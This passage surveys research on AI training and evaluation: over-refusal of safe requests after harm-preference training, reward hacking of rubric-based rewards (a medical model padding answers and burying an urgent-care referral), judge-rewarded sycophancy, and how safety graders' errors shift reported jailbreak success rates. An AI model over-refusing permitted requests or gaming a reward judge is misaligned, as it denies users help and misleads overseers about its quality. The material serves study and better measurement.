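To see what a model would learn from the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models with no earlier safety training. They used direct preference optimisation, which fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the chatbot itself and so needs no separate reward model. They then tested the models on XSTest's safe and unsafe requests.

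| Model and training data | Refused safe requests | Refused unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large, helpfulness and harm | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, helpfulness and harm | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B, helpfulness and harm | 26.0% | 62.5% |

The harm data made the models refuse far more unsafe requests, as intended, but some of the replies counted as refusals only expressed confusion. Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the trained models often wrote that they were sorry but didn't understand. The models had apparently learned this from failed replies that the workers had preferred.

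The models also learned an unintended distinction between safe prompts that mentioned different groups. In a set of prompts that varied the group, GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe ones about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 20% of those with the word "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harm data than in the helpfulness data, so a model could reduce its training error by treating the mention of a group as a sign of danger. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms, GPT-2's refusal rate on safe XSTest requests fell from 33.7% to 23.2%. OPT's rate also fell, but Pythia's rose slightly.

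### Early labels from models

Labels from models can also be too narrow, as Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They trained reward models to discourage chatbots from expressing five traits, including a desire for power and a tendency to seek risk. A language model supplied the labels, following a few written principles for each trait. They then tested the reward models on 500 comparisons for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the more harmless reply.

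As the larger reward models got better at recognising the traits, they agreed less with the crowdworkers about harmlessness. The largest still did better than a reward model trained only on helpfulness. All four crowdworkers had agreed on each comparison, so borderline cases are unlikely to explain the drop in agreement. The labels covered power and self-preservation, so they gave the reward models little information about what crowdworkers thought of insults or crime.

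Reward models trained on labels that reflected broader principles, about what was best for humanity, did better on the crowdworkers' comparisons than the trait models. They even did better than a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harm. One version used the same questions and replies as the trait model and changed only the principles, so the decline came from what the labelling model was told to look for. It isn't evidence that labels from models generally move a reward model away from human judgments.

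### Rubric grades as the reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the usual way to turn rubric grades into a reward without comparisons. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and a judge decides whether a reply meets each one. If $c_j$ is 1 when the reply meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

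$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In their experiments, an essential criterion had a weight of 1 and an optional one 0.3. They also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which worked best. On HealthBench, the resulting model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on 1-to-10 scores that the judge gave without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, both provided the training rewards and graded the test, so some of the gain could reflect its habits as a judge. A smaller gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is harder to explain that way.

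A weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. Suppose a rubric for a question about a baby's fever has ten criteria of equal weight, and one is to tell the parent when to seek urgent care. A reply that omits this and meets the other nine scores 0.9, while a reply that includes it and meets five others scores 0.6.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) shows how much damage this can do. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench using two scores, each out of 100. "Coverage" measures performance on criteria written for each question. "Appropriateness" measures performance on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly.

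| How the judge's verdicts became a reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter replies | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that a reply must meet in full | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When the reward was a weighted sum of the verdicts, the model learned to write about four times as much. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. Limiting the length barely helped. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way the verdicts were added up caused a good part of the problem.

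The study had found the incentive before training by editing the model's answers and rescoring them. Naming an extra item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and a harmless paraphrase raised it by about the same amount.

### A different reading or a gap in the rubric

A reward can rise while replies get worse because the judge applies a criterion differently from people, or because the rubric omits something people care about. A developer can tell these causes apart by changing only the criteria or only the judge. If one judge grades the same replies on two sets of criteria and gets opposite results, the criteria caused the difference. If two judges grade the same replies on the same criteria and disagree, they are applying the criteria differently.

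By the first test, the fall in appropriateness counts as a gap in the rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both coverage and appropriateness, so a difference between judges can't explain why one rose and the other fell. But before training, a model from the same family as the training judge also passed replies that DeepSeek failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, it did so on nearly half. Training apparently moved the chatbot towards replies on which the two judges disagree. A developer who tested the chatbot with the more lenient judge would have underestimated the decline.

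DeepSeek is also an imperfect substitute for physicians. On HealthBench's test of graders, it scored 0.62 against physicians' labels, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, and did worst on criteria about complex responses. When judges saw pairs of replies without a rubric, both DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna tended to prefer the untrained model's medical answers. They disagreed sharply about whether training had improved the science answers. DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 1% of the science pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%.

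*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also separates the judge's errors from limits in the rubric. With weak judges, the chatbot's reward rose without a matching rise in scores from a panel of stronger models. Better judges reduced the problem, but the chatbot's replies still became more complete at the expense of accuracy, relevance and brevity. If a rubric mostly rewards replies for including things, even a flawless judge has no basis for lowering the score of a reply that includes too much.

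*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each batch of replies on a random selection of the criteria, so that a chatbot can't rely on a fixed template. That may make gaps in the rubric harder to exploit, but a judge that misreads "clear" will still do so whenever that criterion is selected. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies faults in the judge directly by giving judges known biases and examining how these lead to reward hacking during training.

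A uniformly strict judge may do less harm in training than in evaluation. The training method in these studies compares several replies to the same prompt, so lowering all their rewards by the same amount changes nothing. But if a judge is so strict that every reply fails a criterion, the chatbot learns nothing from that criterion. This could easily happen with the judges that rejected most of what experts accepted in research plans.

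Developers can also leave the judge less to interpret. *RUBAS* (2026), by Loye, Su and colleagues, used a program to check almost every criterion, such as whether an AI agent had called a forbidden tool, and a judge model only for refusal. Training on these criteria lowered Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 26.0% when a safety classifier's verdict served as the reward. The advantage was smaller with two other models. Qwen3-8B's score for using tools fell slightly, from 83.7% to 79.5%. But a program could check few of the criteria for a good answer to a worried parent.

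### The case for labels from a model

Labels from a model have advantages over the human labels they replace. A developer can base them on a written rule, regenerate them when the rule changes, and avoid the lapses of tired or hurried workers. A rubric also helps the judge. Gunjal and colleagues had judges of various sizes compare practitioner-approved answers with deliberately altered versions. Every judge picked the approved answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

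But consistency helps only if the judge is right. A reward model trained on enough human choices still learns the correct preference even if 30% of those choices are random slips. Training it on a judge that makes the same wrong choice 90% of the time teaches it the wrong preference, with more confidence.

A written rule can make such mistakes easier to find. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 rubric items and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three open models scored replies on the items and used the constitution to rank the replies overall. The researchers then worked out how much weight each item had in each model's rankings.

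The constitution discourages sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, but Gemma's rankings rewarded it. Qwen's were close to neutral, and GPT-OSS's penalised it. All three models had the same text, so the text alone didn't determine the rankings. In an ordinary reward model, Gemma's preference would have been hard to find among billions of parameters. Here it was a single weight with the wrong sign. When the researchers replaced it with a penalty, the trained models became much less likely to change their ratings of a poem or an argument to suit the user.

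Limiting a reward model to a set of rubric items can also keep it from learning a bias in the labels. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Chatbots trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric-based reward hardly changed. The rubric had an item for treating people differently by gender, but none that recorded which gender benefited, so the reward model had little way to learn the stereotype.

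These experiments put limited pressure on the reward. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best replies from a fixed set, so it could not search for new ways to exploit a criterion, whereas Qwen did so with the medical rubrics. The visible weights also show how much each item counts, but not how the judge applies it. A developer can look up and change the weight on facilitating harmful acts, but would still need labelled examples to find out how much assistance the judge counts as facilitating.

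## What safety evaluations report when judges differ

Safety evaluations also need labelled examples, because the harm rate they report depends on the judge's threshold for calling a reply harmful as well as on the chatbot. When a developer reports that 6.6% of a chatbot's replies to dangerous requests were harmful, 6.6% is the share that a judge labelled harmful.

### From the true rate to the reported one

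A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful replies that it labels harmful. Its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmless. Lowering the threshold for labeling a reply harmful raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the judge catches more harmful replies but also mislabels more harmless ones.

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies, of which 200 (2%) are truly harmful, and the developer then replaces the judge.

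| | First judge | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Harmful replies flagged, out of 200 | 170 | 140 |
| Harmless replies flagged, out of 9,800 | 490 | 98 |
| Reported harm rate | 6.6% | 2.4% |

The chatbot now looks nearly three times as safe, although its replies are the same and the new judge misses more of the harmful ones. Most of the change comes from false alarms. Harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms, and 490 of the first judge's 660 flags were wrong. If a chatbot never wrote anything harmful, the first judge would still flag 5% of its replies and the second would flag 1%.

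### Correcting for the judge's errors

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the reported rate $r$ as a mixture of correct flags and false alarms. If $\pi$ is the true rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, then on average

$$r = Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

$$\pi = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

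For the first judge, this is (0.066 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.80, or 2%. The replacement judge's figures also give 2%.

The correction works only if the judge does better than chance, meaning its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. The developer also has to know both figures accurately, especially specificity when the harm is rare. If the developer believed that the first judge's specificity was 0.96 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 3.2%, and with 0.94 it would be 0.8%. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 human-labelled harmless replies. Both figures must also hold for the replies being scored, because a judge tested on one chatbot may make different errors on another.

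The formula also assumes that every reply is either truly harmful or not, and in practice a human label decides which. Suppose physicians would call 2% of a chatbot's answers harmful and crowdworkers would call 4% harmful. The judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on which group it is compared with, so the correction gives 2% with the physicians' labels and 4% with the crowdworkers'. It converts the judge's count into the count one group would have made, but it can't show which group is right. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, acknowledge this limit in their own method for correcting judges. They suggest that for subjective matters such as safety, future methods may have to treat the true label as unknown.

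### Eight graders and the same replies

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors for eight automated graders. All eight graded the same 1,040 replies that two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, gave to adversarial requests. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the replies harmful. The sensitivities and specificities below are calculated from the published counts of misses and false alarms for six of the graders.

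| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | | | 4.6% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.85 | 0.973 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.94 | 0.980 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.56 | 0.994 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.27 | 0.955 | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, scale from 1 to 5, no criteria | 0.67 | 0.984 | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 0.81 | 0.992 | 4.5% |

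With the 1-to-5 scale, GPT-4o labeled the same share of replies harmful as the human raters did, but only because it missed 16 harmful replies and flagged 16 harmless ones. A developer who compared only the overall rates would not have noticed these errors.

That judge's reported rate also depended on the cutoff applied to its scores after grading. Wan and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more as harmful. When they counted only the maximum score, as some papers do, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3%.

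Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear. Llama Guard 3 flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. Others came from plain errors. OpenAI's tool, which received the reply without the request, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

The HarmBench classifier and OpenAI's tool ranked the two models' safety in opposite orders. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance. The success rates were 4.4% and 1.9% by the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% by OpenAI's tool.

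The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of Llama 2's 22 harmful replies but only 10 of Llama 3's 26, mostly because it missed misinformation. Correcting both models' rates with the classifier's overall sensitivity and specificity gives 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3. This correction makes the Llama 2 estimate less accurate and barely improves the Llama 3 estimate, and Llama 3 still looks safer. Correcting each model separately would have worked, but it requires enough human labels for each model. One person provided the human labels here, so another rater's labels might have produced different sensitivities.

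### A ranking that held

Rankings can stay stable even when rates change between judges. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) turned published rulebooks, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, into individual rules and tested whether models followed them. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the replies. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 then rescored a sample of the stored replies, so only the judge changed.

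The clearest example involves the Model Spec's firmest rules, which are marked with words such as "must". On the 40 GPT-4o replies that all three judges scored, the violation rate was 35.0% (14 replies) with Claude as judge, 22.5% (9) with Gemini and 42.5% (17) with GPT-5.4. These differences came entirely from the judges, though the size of the gap is uncertain with so few replies.

The three judges ranked the seven tested models almost identically. Gemini and GPT-5.4 put them in the same order, and Claude's order differed only in one pair, whose scores were 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores varied more, with one model's overall score differing by as much as 0.216 between judges. All three judges also found that two Claude models rarely broke the firmest rules in Anthropic's own document, with rates between 0% and 7.4%. The finding that GPT-4o broke its developer's rules much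 more often than the Claude models broke theirs therefore holds for all three judges, but the size of the difference varies between them.

One expert checked whether the rules were suitable and accurately extracted, but nobody labelled by hand whether replies broke them. Without those labels, nobody can tell which of the three violation rates is closest to a human one, or apply the correction.

Rhodes and Singer also compared GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5.5, using Claude as the judge for both. On a larger matched set, GPT-5.5 broke 31.7% of the firmest rules and GPT-4o broke 41.5%. Scoring the two models with different judges could easily have made that improvement look twice as large or disappear.

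### A ranking that reversed

The ranking of models can also change with the judge. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored five models on *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of harmful requests spread over several turns of conversation, using two newer judges built for safety labelling. The table gives the attack success rate on a single attempt.

| Model under test | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
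| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 54.7% | 58.6% |

The rates for the first two models differ by about 30 percentage points. The two judges also rank the five models in nearly opposite orders (Kendall's tau = −0.6). Qwen3-8B is the least safe according to Qwen3Guard and the safest according to gpt-oss-safeguard.

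A judge can reverse a ranking when its errors depend on which model wrote the reply. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful replies 50% of the time, and a judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. The judge's labels would still put the rates of harmful replies at 46% for the first system and 60% for the second if its sensitivity and specificity were 0.76 and 0.84 on the first system's replies, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second's. Readers couldn't detect this problem in a paper that published only the judge's accuracy.

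The differences in *MultiBreak* are much larger. People labelled a sample of replies that two older judges had also graded. One of those judges was a general GPT model, and the published agreement figures imply that it caught at most about 13% of DeepSeek's harmful replies but at least 88% of Gemini's, so no single correction could fix its scores. Human labels weren't available for the two newer judges, so the table doesn't show which of their rankings is better.

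Rhodes and Singer's judges may have agreed on the order because all three were leading general models that saw the exact rule at issue. Song and colleagues' newer judges were smaller models trained on different ideas of what is unsafe. This explanation is a guess, since there is only one study of each kind. A developer can check whether judges agree by scoring the same replies with a second judge, preferably from another company.

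Claims about large differences are the safest. In Wan and colleagues' data, all eight graders found one attack method far more successful than another on both models. The gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points, so readers can trust which method succeeded more often but not the exact size of the difference.

### Automated graders and biologists

Checking a judge is harder when only specialists can recognise a dangerous answer. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested five models as graders on four benchmarks that people had already graded. The most relevant benchmark is BioTAQ, whose 48 specialised biology questions remain unpublished because the material could be misused. An older open model wrote the answers, and three biologists with doctoral-level training graded them.

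RAND measured how far each grader's grades were from the biologists' average grade, as a fraction of the scale, so an error of 0.12 means 1.2 points out of 10. All the graders in the table used the experts' rubric.

| Grader | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 |
| Three non-experts | 0.187 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 |

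The non-experts were research assistants who had taken at most introductory biology at university. When RAND allowed for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage over them was only 0.015, which could be chance. Without that adjustment, the model appears to do much better than they did. It also cost less than a thousandth as much. These results reasonably support using a capable model instead of non-experts, but they give weaker support for using one instead of biologists. Newer models may do better.

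An average error also doesn't show whether a grader marks too high or too low. A grader that marks every answer 1.2 points too high has the same average error as one that marks half the answers 1.2 points too high and the other half 1.2 points too low. Only the first grader changes the tested model's average score, and with it any conclusion about how well the model can answer questions on dangerous biology.

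RAND's results on HarmBench show that a model judge's error can depend heavily on its rubric. Three people had labelled each of 596 replies for harmful compliance, and GPT-4.1's error was 0.098 with the original rubric. When RAND had a model rewrite the rubric with more structure and detail, GPT-4.1's error rose to 0.436. If a report named only GPT-4.1 as its judge, readers couldn't tell which rubric it had used.

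### Limits for release

A developer may decide in advance to release a chatbot only if fewer than 3% of its replies are harmful. The chatbot in the opening example, whose true rate is 2%, would fail this test with the first judge's estimate of 6.6% and pass with the replacement judge's estimate of 2.4%.

Feng and colleagues adjust the limit to suit the judge. If $\alpha$ is the limit on the true rate, the matching limit on the reported rate is

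$$\alpha' = (1 - Sp) + (Se + Sp - 1)\,\alpha$$

This gives 7.4% for the first judge and 3.1% for the replacement, and the chatbot is below both.

Sensitivity and specificity are only estimates, so the method lowers the limit further to keep the risk of approving an unsafe model at about 5%. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 replies, 20 of them harmful, and the first judge has labelled another 10,000. The limit for that judge falls to about 6.1%, and the chatbot now fails. If the developer had used only the 1,000 human labels, the limit would have been about 2.1%, and the chatbot would have passed because 2.0% of those replies were harmful.

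In the example, adding 10,000 labels from a fairly good judge made it harder to recognise a safe chatbot. Feng and colleagues prove a condition for when judge labels help, and neither judge meets it. At a harm rate of 2%, uncertainty about false alarms outweighs the benefit of the extra labels. Both judges would meet the condition if the limit were 25% and the true rate were 20%. The limits are rough because the calculation uses an approximation that Feng and colleagues warn is less precise for rare failures.

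Rare failures are also hard to measure with human labels, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) studies this problem in detail. If 2% of replies are harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain no harmful replies about 13% of the time, and even a perfect judge would then report a harm rate of zero.

### Rates from different papers

Comparing rates across papers is even riskier, because more than the judge may have changed. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on adversarial testing, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Only 5 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the grading model.

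"Success" can also mean getting a harmful reply on a single attempt or on at least one of several hundred. Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that compared a single-attempt success rate with one that allowed 392 attempts per request. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, at least one of 392 will do so about 98% of the time.

The requests used in a safety evaluation may not all be harmful. One of 160 requests that another study had classed as harmful asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in that set about political activities and decided that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, with seven borderline. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety.

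*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that testers had applied consistently to the leading models. It avoided comparing figures across papers whose protocols measured different things, and recommended evaluations that keep the versions in use fixed.

### What a report should state

Readers can allow for a judge's threshold only if a report describes the judge and how it compares with people. At a minimum, the report should give:

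1. The judge's exact version and settings, and the cut-off that turns its scores into labels.
2. The full text of the rubric and prompt, and whether the judge saw the request as well as the reply.
3. Who supplied the human labels, what instructions and expertise they had, how many replies they labelled, and how often they agreed before settling their differences. Wan and colleagues note that a rater who programs can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.
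4. The judge's sensitivity and specificity for each rubric term and each tested model, with a count of how often it used each label.

Reporting agreement separately for each term matters because a judge can match human raters almost perfectly on "refusal" and do noticeably worse on "unsafe compliance" for the same replies. Counting how often a grader uses each label would show if it never uses "comply".

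Developers should also keep the tested models' replies and the exact prompts sent to the judge. Rhodes and Singer did, which let them rescore old replies without running the models again. A developer who replaces a judge can rescore the stored replies to check whether the scores have shifted, changed order or bunched together.

In a useful entry for the example chatbot, evaluators would report that people labelled a random 1,000 replies and called 2.0% of them harmful, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1% to 3%. They would also report that the judge flagged 6.6% of 10,000 replies, and that its sensitivity was 0.85 and its specificity 0.95 against those people's labels. A reader could then work out that about three quarters of the judge's flags were probably false alarms.
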